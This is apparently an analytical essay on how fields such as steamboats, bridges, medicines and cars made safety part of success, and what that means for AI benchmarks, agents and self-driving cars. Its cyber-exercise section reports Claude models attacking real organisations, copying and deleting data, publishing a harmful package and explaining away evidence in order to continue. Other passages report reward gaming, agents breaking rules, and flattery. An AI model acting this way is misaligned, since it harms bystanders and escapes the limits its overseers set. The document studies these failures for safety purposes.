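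Often the best policy is to use both regulation and liability. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would need if nobody could sue, because the most dangerous companies will exceed it to avoid paying damages. Liability adds nothing to regulation if companies own very little or almost never face a suit. Regulation is unnecessary if companies can always pay damages and victims always sue, at least while companies understand their own risks.

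The steamboat laws fit this model well. The 1838 law relied on lawsuits against owners who often could not have paid, and it was much less effective than the pressure test of 1852.

### What lawsuits did for product safety

According to *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2010), American courts, rather than legislatures, created strict product liability in the 1960s and 1970s. This rule holds a maker responsible for a defective product even if nobody can show that the maker was careless. By then medicines needed approval, and federal car standards were being introduced. Strict liability therefore came too late to explain either change, though it might have made products safer afterwards.

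Polinsky and Shavell reviewed the existing research and found little sign of such an effect. Makers of small aircraft paid $24 million to fight and settle claims in 1976 and $210 million in 1986, yet the rate of fatal accidents fell more slowly after strict liability took effect than before. One study concluded that liability had made flying more dangerous, because it reduced sales of new aircraft and people kept flying old ones. Lawsuits over the childhood vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from about two a year in the late 1970s to 217 a year in the mid-1980s, but the vaccine stayed essentially the same.

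For cars, they rely on John Graham, who found no detectable effect of liability on deaths between 1950 and 1988. Graham also examined five dangers, including the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto, which could explode in a crash. In his judgment, carmakers responded mainly to bad publicity and to regulators. Lawsuits may have sped up some improvements and generated some of the publicity, but he thought each improvement would eventually have happened without them.

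All three products already had attentive buyers and active regulators, so lawsuits could add less to safety. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge this and think the case for liability is stronger when the victims are not the firm's customers. Their evidence has little bearing on oil spills or chemical explosions.

### Insurers as private regulators

An insurer can correct one of the problems in Shavell's model. Suppose the law requires the chemical company to carry insurance for the full $100 million. If victims sue half the time, a fair premium is $500,000 a year without the safety system and $250,000 with it. The company now saves $250,000 in premiums by spending $200,000 on the safety system, even though it could never have paid for an explosion itself.

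Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that insurers could create better safety incentives than governments in some areas, because they are good at collecting the information that standards require. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, they add that regulators are not paid for performance. Insurers can also inspect a customer, refuse cover, or leave the customer to pay the first part of any loss.

But insurance also weakens the incentive to be careful, since somebody else pays for the accident. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers reduce harm on balance only if their precautions outweigh moral hazard, which depends largely on what they can observe. Shavell explains in his 2008 entry that if an insurer can observe how careful a customer is, it can charge for the actual risk, and the customer then chooses the right level of care. If it can't, the usual compromise is partial cover, and the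 customer takes less care than would be ideal.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) uses the same reasoning to predict that insurers will be most useful against rare, very large accidents that hurt third parties. He reasons that makers have too little incentive to prevent these accidents, because their customers are not the ones hurt and they can lose no more than their assets. Trout cites research finding that compulsory insurance improved outcomes in oil and gas drilling. In his account, car insurers paid for crash research because a few large companies could share the cost. Carmakers and drivers had neglected it, since competing carmakers could not keep all the benefits and millions of drivers could hardly organise it. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, but he concedes that this kind of cooperation is unusual, and that insurers would need a carefully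 designed legal mandate to do much about the largest AI risks.

Cybersecurity is the sceptics' best example. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that insurers have tried for more than two decades to make their customers more secure and have largely failed. Many insurers assess a company with a long questionnaire that misses how well it has set up its defences. They then base the premium mostly on the company's revenue and industry, so spending more on security may not lower it. Insurers did not foresee the jump in claims for ransomware (programs that lock a victim's files until somebody pays) in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many premiums in response. They often could not learn from the claims, because the lawyers they sent to manage an incident sometimes preferred not to record which defences had been in place.

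Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password, standard in industry. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that many insurers require it, but say insurers often lack good evidence about which measures work best. Insurers may well have spread some useful habits, then, without lowering the overall risk much. Boiler inspectors had an easier job because they could test the plates by tapping them, and corrosion does not adapt to inspections as attackers adapt to security measures.

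### Regulators, licences and disasters

A regulator who can refuse a product makes safety a condition of success if they apply a real standard, but the steamboat inspectors of 1838 had no such standard to apply.

Licensing puts the pressure on the engineer instead of the product, and a client who dislikes a licensed engineer's answer cannot legally turn to someone without a licence. According to the National Society of Professional Engineers' *Professional Regulation*, people who benefited from the lack of standards opposed the first licensing law, in Wyoming.

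Disasters then pushed a few states to license engineers. California set up a registration board for civil engineers after the St. Francis Dam failed in 1928 and killed an estimated 400 people. ASCE Texas Section's *Catalysts for Regulation and Licensure in Engineering in the United States* names only California and Texas as states where a disaster was the catalyst, and says that 40 states already had licensing laws when a Texas school exploded in 1937.

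Software engineers never accepted licensing. NCEES, the American council that runs engineering licence exams, introduced a software exam in 2013. Nineteen people registered for it in 2018, and the council dropped it the following year.

Disasters matter more to legislation on products. The cost of a safety law falls on a few companies that know what they stand to lose, while its benefits are spread over many people who will never know it saved them. The companies therefore usually lobby harder. A disaster gives the law's supporters the names and photographs of victims, and a few months of public anger. That is enough time to pass a bill that has already been drafted, as Congress did for medicines in 1938, but probably not to write a new one.

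### The six fields compared

The table shows which causes were at work when each field made safety a condition of success. "Late" means a cause arrived after the change, and "absent" means it was missing or too weak to matter. The boiler entries are for American passenger steamboats. For fusion, the coupling entry refers to confining the plasma, and the other entries refer to keeping radioactive material in. Software has not made the change for most kinds of flaw, so its entries describe the present.

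| | Structures | Medicines | Fusion | Boilers | Cars | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When safety became a condition | By the 1870s | 1938 | Before any power plant | 1852 | 1966 | Mostly not yet |
| Coupling | Present | Absent | Present | Present | Absent | Absent |
| Visible harm, traced to a maker | Present | Present | Absent | Present | Present | Absent |
| Victims are buyers | Absent | Present | Absent | Absent | Present | Present |
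| Theory for calculating safety | Present | Late | Present | Present | Late | Absent |
| Liability and insurance | Late | Late | Absent | Present | Late | Absent |
| Regulator who can refuse | Late | Present | Present | Present | Present | Absent |
| Licensed designers | Late | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Disaster | Present | Present | Absent | Present | Absent | Present |

Some of these entries are debatable. American carmakers certify their own cars, but they may not sell one that breaks the standards, so the regulator counts as present. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that software makers escape most liability because customers have to accept contracts that disclaim it. Courts threw out similar disclaimers for physical goods decades ago. Cars have no entry for a disaster because crashes killed people a few at a time, and the scandal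 that helped pass the 1966 law was about a carmaker's use of private detectives.

Coupling was not necessary, since safety became part of the success criterion for medicines and cars without it. It was also not enough, because steamboat owners had been losing their boats in explosions for more than thirty years before Congress required a pressure test.

Buyers did not force the change by protecting themselves. Structures and boilers changed even though most of the people at risk had not bought them. Patients, drivers and software users had good reason to want safe products, but they could not tell which products were safe, and their purchases kept dangerous ones on sale.

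A theory of safety seems to have mattered most in structural engineering, where engineers adopted safety margins long before officials could enforce them. It mattered much less for steamboats, whose owners kept using weak boilers for sixteen years after the Franklin Institute's experiments. Medicines and cars changed before anyone had good numerical measures of their safety. The law on well-controlled drug trials and the published crash tests both came later.

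No field needed liability to make safety part of its success criterion, and liability applied to steamboats from 1838 without much benefit. Licensing is even less likely to have caused the change, because five of the six fields have no licensed designers and the sixth licensed them only after it had adopted safety margins. Licensed people can also work in a careless system. The American doctors who handed out unapproved thalidomide tablets were all licensed.

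Disasters don't explain every case either. Cars changed without one. Several worldwide software outbreaks led to new rules inside companies but not to any general condition of sale. Factory boilers killed hundreds of people in Britain in the 1860s, but Parliament did not require regular inspections until 1901.

Visible harm that people could trace to a maker was a more consistent factor, present in all four fields that changed after people had been hurt. Fusion is the exception, but its regulators borrowed their rules from other uses of radioactive material, whose dangers were well known. Such harm may be almost necessary, though the long delay on steamboats shows that it is not enough by itself.

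That leaves the regulator who can refuse a product. Every field in the table that had one changed, though structures changed without one. This looks like the strongest result, but it is partly circular, because for medicines, boilers and cars, giving a regulator that power was all or most of the change. It also doesn't explain why Congress acted in those years and not earlier.

### What six cases can prove

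The philosopher John Stuart Mill described the logic of such comparisons in 1843. In his method of difference, two cases differ in only one respect. If the effect occurs in just one of them, that difference is the cause or part of it. In his weaker method of agreement, several cases share the effect and only one other circumstance, which is taken to be the cause.

Sekhon, in *Quality Meets Quantity*, explains that these methods work only under very strict conditions. The effect must have a single possible cause, which always produces it. Every case must be classified correctly, and each candidate cause must be able to occur without the others. Lieberson, in *Small N's and big conclusions*, adds that the causes must not interact. The six fields violate all of these conditions. Structural engineers and drug regulators came to count safety as part of success by different routes. In medicine,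 a disaster mattered partly because a bill was ready. Disasters also tend to produce regulators, who then pay for research, so several possible causes occur together and nobody can tell which one produced the change.

Sekhon recommends instead comparing the probability of the effect when the cause is present with its probability when the cause is absent. Three of the four fields with a disaster made safety a condition of success, and so did both fields without one. Taken literally, these figures mean that disasters reduce the chance of reform from 100% to 75%. If we count the deaths on American roads as a disaster, the figures become four out of five and one out of one. Neither pair of numbers is reliable, because with only six cases a single doubtful entry can change the result a good deal.

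Another problem is that writers on safety tend to choose fields that succeeded as their cases. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, shows how this kind of selection can mislead. Many scholars had studied a few fast-growing economies, such as Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil, noticed that their governments all tightly controlled workers, and concluded that this helped them to grow. Geddes scored a much larger group of developing countries from 1 to 4 on how harshly they treated labour. Among East Asian countries alone, repression appeared to account for 56% of the variation in growth. In the larger group it accounted for only 7%, and more repressive countries tended to grow slightly more slowly. Slow-growing countries had repressed their workers just as often, but the earlier studies had left them out.

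Five of the six fields here made safety part of their success criterion, at least for some dangers. A fair test of what caused that change would need many more fields that did not make it, including ones that had disasters, good theories and angry victims. Even a complete list of today's industries would be misleading if the most dangerous technologies had disappeared. Hydrogen-filled passenger airships, for example, went out of use after the *Hindenburg* fire of 1937. Waldner and Smith's *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* describes the same problem in studies that include every existing country but none that failed to survive.

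Falling death rates don't show that safety became part of the success criterion either, because products can become safer while the criterion stays the same. Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* notes that if better steel or cheaper sensors reduce the cost of a given level of safety, a company will find it worthwhile to provide more safety. Steamboat explosions and car deaths had both fallen substantially, relative to the distance people travelled, before Congress passed the laws of 1852 and 1966.

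The table is better for refuting claims that a cause is always necessary or always sufficient, since one clear counterexample is enough if the entry is right. It cannot show how much a cause contributed where it was present, or how likely a new field is to change if a cause appears there.

Comparisons within a single field come closer to Mill's method of difference. One example is to compare steamboats just before and just after the 1852 law. Another is to compare the drug lovastatin with the supplement red yeast rice, which can contain the same molecule but does not need approval before sale. The approval requirement may not explain the whole difference in quality between the drug and the supplement, because a careless company has more reason to choose the supplement market.

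## How AI research decides that a system works

The maker of lovastatin has to show a regulator that the drug is safe, whereas AI developers largely choose which results to publish about a new model. They usually lead with benchmark scores. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, lists which benchmarks the developers of seven well-known models reported, out of nine for capability and nine for safety or "responsible AI". The capability benchmarks include GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software. The safety benchmarks include StrongREJECT, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, and BBQ, which measures social bias.

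| Model | Capability benchmarks reported, out of 9 | Safety benchmarks reported, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |

Developers filled 36 of the 63 capability entries and 5 of the 63 safety entries. Developers may have tested a model even where an entry is blank. Stanford HAI notes that the companies run their own safety tests and hire people to attack their models, but seldom publish the results in a form that outsiders can compare. Some of the listed safety tests are also several years old, and developers may have moved on to others. Still, a customer can use published scores to compare how well two models do mathematics, but usually not how well they resist misuse. Independent testing sites don't supply the missing safety results,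 because they too mostly evaluate reasoning, programming and mathematics.

Research papers show a similar division. Papers on responsible AI made up about 8% of those accepted at each of four large general conferences in 2025. That share has hardly changed since 2019, although the number of such papers has more than quadrupled at the six conferences that Stanford HAI tracks. The category includes privacy, fairness and transparency as well as security and safety, which accounted for 641 of the 1,521 responsible AI papers. Security and safety papers therefore probably made up around 3% or 4% of all papers at the general conferences.

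A low share of safety papers could mean that AI researchers neglect safety, or that they include it in all their work, as engineers include a safety margin in every beam calculation. In the second case, few would label their papers as safety research, and a keyword search would miss them. Published scores are better evidence because developers use them to show that a model is good.

### What users prefer and what customers pay for

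Developers also find out which answers people like. On Arena, a public website, users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings, much as chess federations do. If two models have ratings R₁ and R₂, the chance that users prefer the first is approximately

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes. Voters can tell more easily whether an answer is clear and friendly than whether it is true, and they cannot see what the same model would do for someone with worse intentions.

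In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Users in a trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because the measurements looked good. OpenAI then promised to treat such concerns as a condition of success that could block a release, instead of weighing them against favourable trial results.

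Revenue is a broader measure of what users want, but like other sales figures, it mostly reflects harm to the customer rather than to third parties. A McKinsey survey of business leaders outside China, reported by Stanford HAI, suggests which harms concern customers. In 2025, 74% considered inaccuracy a relevant risk of using AI and 72% named cybersecurity, while only 16% named the displacement of workers and 7% physical safety. Many of these businesses don't use AI in ways that could injure anyone, so the last figure doesn't necessarily show indifference. But a developer that listened only to its paying customers would hear much more about wrong answers than about harm to third parties.

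Customers don't always act even on the harms they worry about. In the same survey, 44% considered unintended actions by AI systems a relevant risk, and 29% were doing something about it.

### How a scoring rule shapes behaviour

A benchmark can encourage a fault without mentioning it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this happens with hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods that a model states with confidence. They asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

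Language models make up answers partly because of the first stage of training. No pattern connects people's names to their birthdays, so a model can only memorise them. If a fifth of the birthdays in its training text appear just once, Kalai and colleagues expect it to get at least a fifth of such questions wrong at that stage. Developers could then train it to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so guessing never scores worse than that. A model with a 60% chance of being right would average 0.6 points by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know".

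Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs 3 points, while "I don't know" still earns 0. If p is the probability of being right, a guess is worth

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a mistake loses 3 and abstaining scores 0, a model that is 60% confident can expect −0.6 points from guessing, so it does better to abstain. Guessing breaks even at 75% confidence. A penalty of t/(1 − t) makes guessing worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above t. An examiner who wants answers only from models that are at least 90% sure would deduct 9 points for each mistake.

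OpenAI published a comparison of two of its models alongside the paper. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. Ordinary grading puts the older model slightly ahead. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, the newer model scores −56 per 100 questions and the older one −201. The second ranking is surely closer to what a doctor or lawyer would want.

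Researchers have built separate tests for hallucination for years. Kalai and colleagues think that adding more will achieve little while the main benchmarks reward guessing. They checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine of them grade answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but under its instructions "I don't know" may score lower than an answer containing a falsehood. They therefore propose adding penalties for wrong answers to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, and stating in each question how confident a model should be before answering.

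This is a weighted score with an explicit weight. Kalai and colleagues concede that the penalty would ideally reflect the real harm of each mistake, which depends on who is asking and why, but that setting such penalties is impractical. They also treat all errors as equally bad. Their argument is mathematical, and they did not train a model on the revised benchmarks to see whether it hallucinated less. Customers might resist the change, since a chatbot that often says it doesn't know can seem less useful than one that is confidently wrong.

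AA-Omniscience, a 6,000-question test from the company Artificial Analysis, now uses this kind of scoring. It rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and gives refusals zero. It also reports a hallucination rate, which is how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of holding back, among the questions it failed to get right. Stanford HAI reports rates from 22% to 94% across 26 models. But AA-Omniscience is an extra benchmark, and Kalai and colleagues expect developers to neglect those.

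### Scores that count only safe successes

Some benchmarks go further and make safety a condition of success. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) does this for web agents, AI systems that operate websites on a person's behalf. It has 375 office tasks, with 3,057 rules attached, in three programs that manage software projects, an online shop and customer records. Some rules require the agent to ask before it deletes anything, and others forbid it to open certain pages, invent missing data or obey instructions an attacker has hidden in a form. If a user's request conflicts with the organisation's rules, the agent must follow the rules.

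Researchers usually score an agent by the share of tasks it completes. Levy and colleagues add "completion under policy", which gives credit only if the agent completes the task without breaking any rule. If the rules require an agent to ask before deleting a record, it gets no credit for deleting the right record without asking, or for being too cautious to delete anything.

The three agents Levy and colleagues tested completed 24.3% of the tasks on average, but only 15.0% within the rules, so about 38% of their successes involved a violation. The rate of completion within the rules was 18.2% for tasks with a single rule and 7.1% for tasks with five or more, while the overall completion rate hardly changed. The scoring was lenient, since an agent had three attempts at each task and needed only one to succeed. When all three attempts had to succeed within the rules, the agents completed between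 2% and 5% of the tasks.

The gap between the two scores is a poor measure of safety on its own. WebVoyager, the weakest agent, had the smallest gap. It completed 12.8% of tasks, and 10.3% without breaking a rule. Levy and colleagues think it rarely got far enough into a task for a rule to matter. All three agents ran on GPT-4o, which is several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

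The same scoring problem affects how agents learn. Many developers let an agent save the steps of a successful run as a reusable skill. In *SkillHarness*, Chen, Yi and colleagues (2026) point out that a run can succeed by unsafe means, which the agent then repeats. They had an agent record failures and rule violations as well as successes, and check those records before reusing a skill. Unsafe skills fell by 57.1%, and the agent's success rate rose by 19% on average. At least for this kind of agent, some unsafe habits also hurt performance.

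*BaxBench* (2025) gives code a single score for working and being secure. Language models write the server side of a web application, such as a calculator that other programs can use over the internet. Researchers combined 28 applications with 14 programming frameworks to make 392 tasks. They run each program to check that it does its job, then attack it. A calculator that adds correctly still fails if it runs any command a stranger types into it. When the benchmark appeared, the best score for working code was about 60%, and the best for code that was both working and secure was about 35%. Roughly half of the working programs had a security flaw that the researchers could exploit.

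Models have since improved a good deal. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (October 2026) describes a run of the 28 applications in one framework in which 26 programs worked and 17 were also secure. Its main experiment shows why the choice of score matters. In three runs, it compared ordinary requests with a system that gave the model relevant security requirements. With ordinary requests, 51 of 73 working programs (70%) were secure, compared with 49 of 58 (84%) with the requirements. A larger share of working programs was secure with the requirements, but fewer programs worked, so the number that both worked and were secure fell from 51 to 49 out of 84 attempts.

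Endor Labs, a security company, runs a harder test on real software, with hidden security checks based on how human developers fixed a known flaw. In April 2026, its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 first when run in the programming tool Cursor. The pair produced working code in 84.9% of cases and secure code in 24.0%. The same model in OpenAI's own tool, Codex, scored 62.6% and 22.4%. Using Cursor instead of Codex thus added 22 percentage points of working code but less than two of secure code. Endor Labs sells products that find such flaws, so it has an interest in showing they are common. A later Endor Labs post, which ranks Claude Fable 5.1 first, explains that the company also had to exclude results where an agent looked up the known fix instead of working it out.

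These tests also have faults. *SecPI* (2026) suggests that models may do badly on BaxBench partly because its format is unfamiliar to them. Missed flaws may be a more serious problem. In *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025), researchers had a language model write new attacks for the BaxBench applications, and these marked more than twice as many programs as insecure as the human experts' attacks had. For 39% of the applications, the new attacks looked for the same flaw as the experts' attacks, but more thoroughly. Some attacks in both sets were unfair, particularly those that overload a program whose instructions set no limit on traffic, but passing still shows only that a program resisted the attacks that were tried.

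### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

Safety scores that mostly measure capability could mislead even if developers reported them as fully as capability scores. Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues examined this problem in *Safetywashing* (2024), whose title refers to presenting progress in capability as progress in safety.

They collected the scores of dozens of language models on standard capability benchmarks and reduced them to one number per model. To do so, they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that best captures the differences between models. They then ranked the models by this number and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. For n models, when no two tie, the rank correlation is

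1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability. If a safety test ranks them 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, the correlation is 0.9, and the test has added little. If it ranks them 3, 1, 5, 2, 4, the correlation is 0.3, and it is measuring something else.

Ren and colleagues found that scores on several well-known safety tests correlated strongly with general capability. These included TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, and ETHICS, which asks for moral judgments. A developer could improve on both just by training a larger model. Tests of social bias and of resistance to deliberate attack correlated much less with capability. On WMDP, which measures knowledge that could help someone make weapons, more capable models were generally more dangerous. Ren and colleagues recommended that researchers report these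 correlations and concentrate on safety problems that general progress won't solve.

A property that improves with capability can still matter a great deal for safety. A model that gives a patient accurate information is safer than one that doesn't, whatever the reason for its accuracy. When the correlation is high, developers who care only about performance will improve the property anyway, somewhat as in fusion. That is a good reason to spend scarce safety research elsewhere, but not to drop the test. The correlations also depend on which models the researchers include. If they compare very weak models with very strong ones, almost any test that requires understanding the question will seem to track capability.

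The correlations also need not last. On AA-Omniscience, Anthropic's small Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26%, compared with 46% for the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6, 61% for the still larger Opus 4.6, and 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. These models know more than Haiku, so they have fewer questions left to get wrong, but they are less likely to decline to answer when they don't know. Truthfulness about common misconceptions may have improved with capability, but honesty about ignorance did not. Safety under attack is another partial exception. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models earned good ratings in ordinary use on AILuminate, a general safety test, but that every model tested did worse when people tried to get around its safeguards.

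### When the objective leaves out a limit

Systems that learn by trial and error are especially good at finding what a score omits. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems surprising the researchers who built them. It illustrates the problem with a cleaning robot that, if rewarded for reducing visible clutter, may push everything under the table. The accounts show that this happens in many branches of AI, but a collection of striking stories can't show how often.

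Dharna and colleagues mention fusion control as an application where such a gap would be alarming. In 2022 Jonas Degrave and colleagues, from DeepMind and a Swiss fusion laboratory, reported that a neural network trained in a simulator had controlled the magnets of a real tokamak in Lausanne. They rewarded the network for giving the plasma the right shape, position and current. That reward alone would not discourage it from pushing the equipment to its limits, since a well-shaped plasma gets the same score when the coils are close to overload. The researchers therefore also ended the simulated run and applied a penalty when the controller entered conditions they wanted it to avoid. They could do this because tokamak engineers already knew many of the limits.

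The designers of some cybersecurity tests relied on a barrier instead, and it failed. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, Anthropic describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during exercises that measure hacking ability. Each model had to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, called a flag. According to Anthropic's first report, in July, the exercises prescribed no method.

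The model was told that it had no internet access, but an outside company had set up the exercises wrongly and left the connection open. The instructions did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. In seven runs of about 10 to 34 hours each, models searched for the flag on computers unrelated to the exercise. One attacked a real company whose name resembled that of the fictional target, copied its users' data and deleted records. Another published a harmful software package, which 15 outside systems installed. A third stopped when it realised that its surroundings were real.

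A model in such an exercise succeeds if it finds the flag. The goal included no penalty for harming a bystander. It didn't need one while the network was sealed, just as DQN's game score didn't need one while the program could only play Atari. The models also ran without the filters Anthropic adds to its released products, which is normal when testers want to know what a model can do. Once the network was open, safety depended on the model's own restraint.

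The missing limit explains only part of what happened. When Anthropic reran sections of the exercises with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often, so a stated limit would probably have helped there. Claude Mythos 5, which had published the harmful package, was harder to stop. It kept saying that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence against this, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic found two faults: a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way favoured continuing, and a willingness to risk harm to finish the task.

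The investigation did not find a single cause for the incidents. Biased reasoning appeared in some training runs but did not become more common as training went on, which counts against the theory that the scoring had taught it. Further training aimed at good conduct reduced it. In a simulated copy of the most serious incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic's safety tests before release missed these problems because none combined mixed signs about whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution. The company has since added such a test.

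### Self-driving cars

AI developers come closest to built-in safety with self-driving cars. A self-driving taxi that crashes has also failed as a taxi, because the crash ends the trip, damages a vehicle that the company usually owns and may injure a paying passenger. The car therefore has to avoid serious collisions, at least, to do its job. Stanford HAI says that such cars have reached mass deployment "with promising early safety records".

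Regulators can also take driverless cars off the road. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car struck her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis a year later.

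The most detailed safety figures come from Waymo. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for the company, compared 56.7 million miles driven by its driverless cars up to January 2025 with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had about 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury, though the margin of error was wide, roughly 40% to 99%, because such crashes are rare. They also had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. A later company update, covering 96 million miles up to June 2025, put the reduction in serious injury crashes at 91%.

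Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving car safety, has argued that this is still too little driving to judge the death rate, and the arithmetic supports him. American drivers have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so 56.7 million miles of average driving would produce about 0.7. A car as dangerous as the average one would have a 51% chance of causing none over that distance. To show with 95% confidence that a car is safer than average, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death, and more if there were any.

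The human benchmark is also easier to beat than it may sound, because it includes people who were drunk, exhausted or driving old cars with poor brakes. Waymo's staff chose the methods, although outsiders can check much of the work because companies have to report crashes to the government. The cars had also done most of their driving on city streets, so the results are weak evidence about motorways. These limits make the exact size of the advantage uncertain, especially for the worst crashes, but they don't make an 85% reduction likely to be an illusion.

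Crash figures also miss dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times. Federal regulators had already opened an investigation after a similar case in Atlanta, and Waymo recalled its software that December. The cars had completed their trips without a collision, so the violations would not have shown up in the company's revenue or crash rate. Texas can suspend a human driver's licence for repeated violations of this kind.

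## Should AI follow these fields? The argument premise by premise

Someone who wants AI to be more like bridge building would count Waymo's trips past stopped school buses as failures, even though the cars reached their destinations. The general argument for judging AI systems this way has four premises:

1. Making safety part of the success criterion made the other fields safer.
2. AI resembles those fields in the respects that made this work.
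3. People can state a safety criterion for AI and test whether a system meets it.
4. Building safety in does more good than a strong, separate field of AI safety.

If all four are true, AI researchers should build safety in.

### Did built-in safety make the other fields safer?

The steamboat law of 1852 is good evidence that making safety part of what counts as working reduced failures, because explosions fell well below the earlier trend once a boat needed a sound boiler to carry passengers. Bridges look like an even better example. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that the failure rate later fell below 0.4% per decade. That is more than a sixtyfold improvement, but the estimates come from different sources and may not count failures in the same way.

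But engineers were already using safety factors in the 1870s. Dalrymple and colleagues credit the improvement to a deeper theoretical understanding of structures. A designer who rejects every bridge that fails his check will still build dangerous ones if he, like Thomas Bouch at the Tay Bridge, makes no special allowance for wind. Knowledge alone wasn't enough either, since the Franklin Institute's experiments did not stop steamboat owners from using weak boilers.

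Making safety a condition of success therefore reduces harm when people know how to check for the danger, which is a weaker form of the premise. AI researchers need not wait until they have perfect checks. American drug companies ran far more well-controlled trials once the 1962 law required them. But scientists already knew how to run such trials, and the law mainly made companies pay for them.

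A safer field can also be less useful, as Peltzman argued about medicines. Russell and Pinker disagreed about this in their Future of Life Institute conversation, both using nuclear power as an example. Russell said that Chernobyl had shrunk the nuclear industry by a factor of ten, so neglecting the risks had deprived people of the benefits. Pinker said exaggerated fear of accidents had kept countries from building plants that would have limited climate change. Russell's figure can't refer to electricity output, because the world's nuclear plants produce more now than in 1986, but construction of new plants did slow greatly. Both explanations could be true, since a real accident can cause exaggerated fear.

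### Is AI enough like them?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Writers who make this comparison usually point out that both technologies could transform society, have peaceful and military uses, and could do harm on a global scale. These are good reasons to want AI to be safe, but they don't show that the methods that worked for reactors would work for AI. The same writers also list differences: software is harder to monitor than uranium, AI is changing faster, private companies lead its development, and there is no agreement about its risks like the one that followed Hiroshima.

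Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even so, because it can supply concepts, warnings and bolder policy ideas. Toby Ord, one of the reviewed authors, found that Soviet spies had obtained key secrets of the American bomb project. He concluded that AI developers shouldn't postpone safety work until just before they build a very powerful system, because close rivals would leave them little time. A warning like this can apply without the close resemblance to AI that copying another field's success criterion requires. Hatz also left out works that make no recommendations for AI, so scholars who looked for lessons and found none are probably missing from the review.

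The most important difference for built-in safety is that a general-purpose AI system has no fixed use. American engineers design an office floor to hold 50 pounds per square foot and the floor under a library's book stacks to hold 150. They can look up the load because they know what the room is for. The same language model may write a wedding speech and then the control software for a water pump, and no table lists the demands that people will make on it.

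Medicines have a milder version of this problem. The FDA approves a drug for stated uses, but American doctors may prescribe it for others and often do. The agency judges the uses it knows about and leaves the rest to licensed doctors. AI developers could likewise set a standard for each important use, but chatbot users aren't licensed and nobody checks what they ask for.

The problem mostly disappears when an AI product has one job. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) describes a cancer hospital in Houston that spent $62 million over five years on a version of IBM's Watson meant to recommend treatments. When the project ended, no doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on patients. In medicine, a tool that recommends treatments has failed if doctors cannot trust it, whether or not it contains AI.

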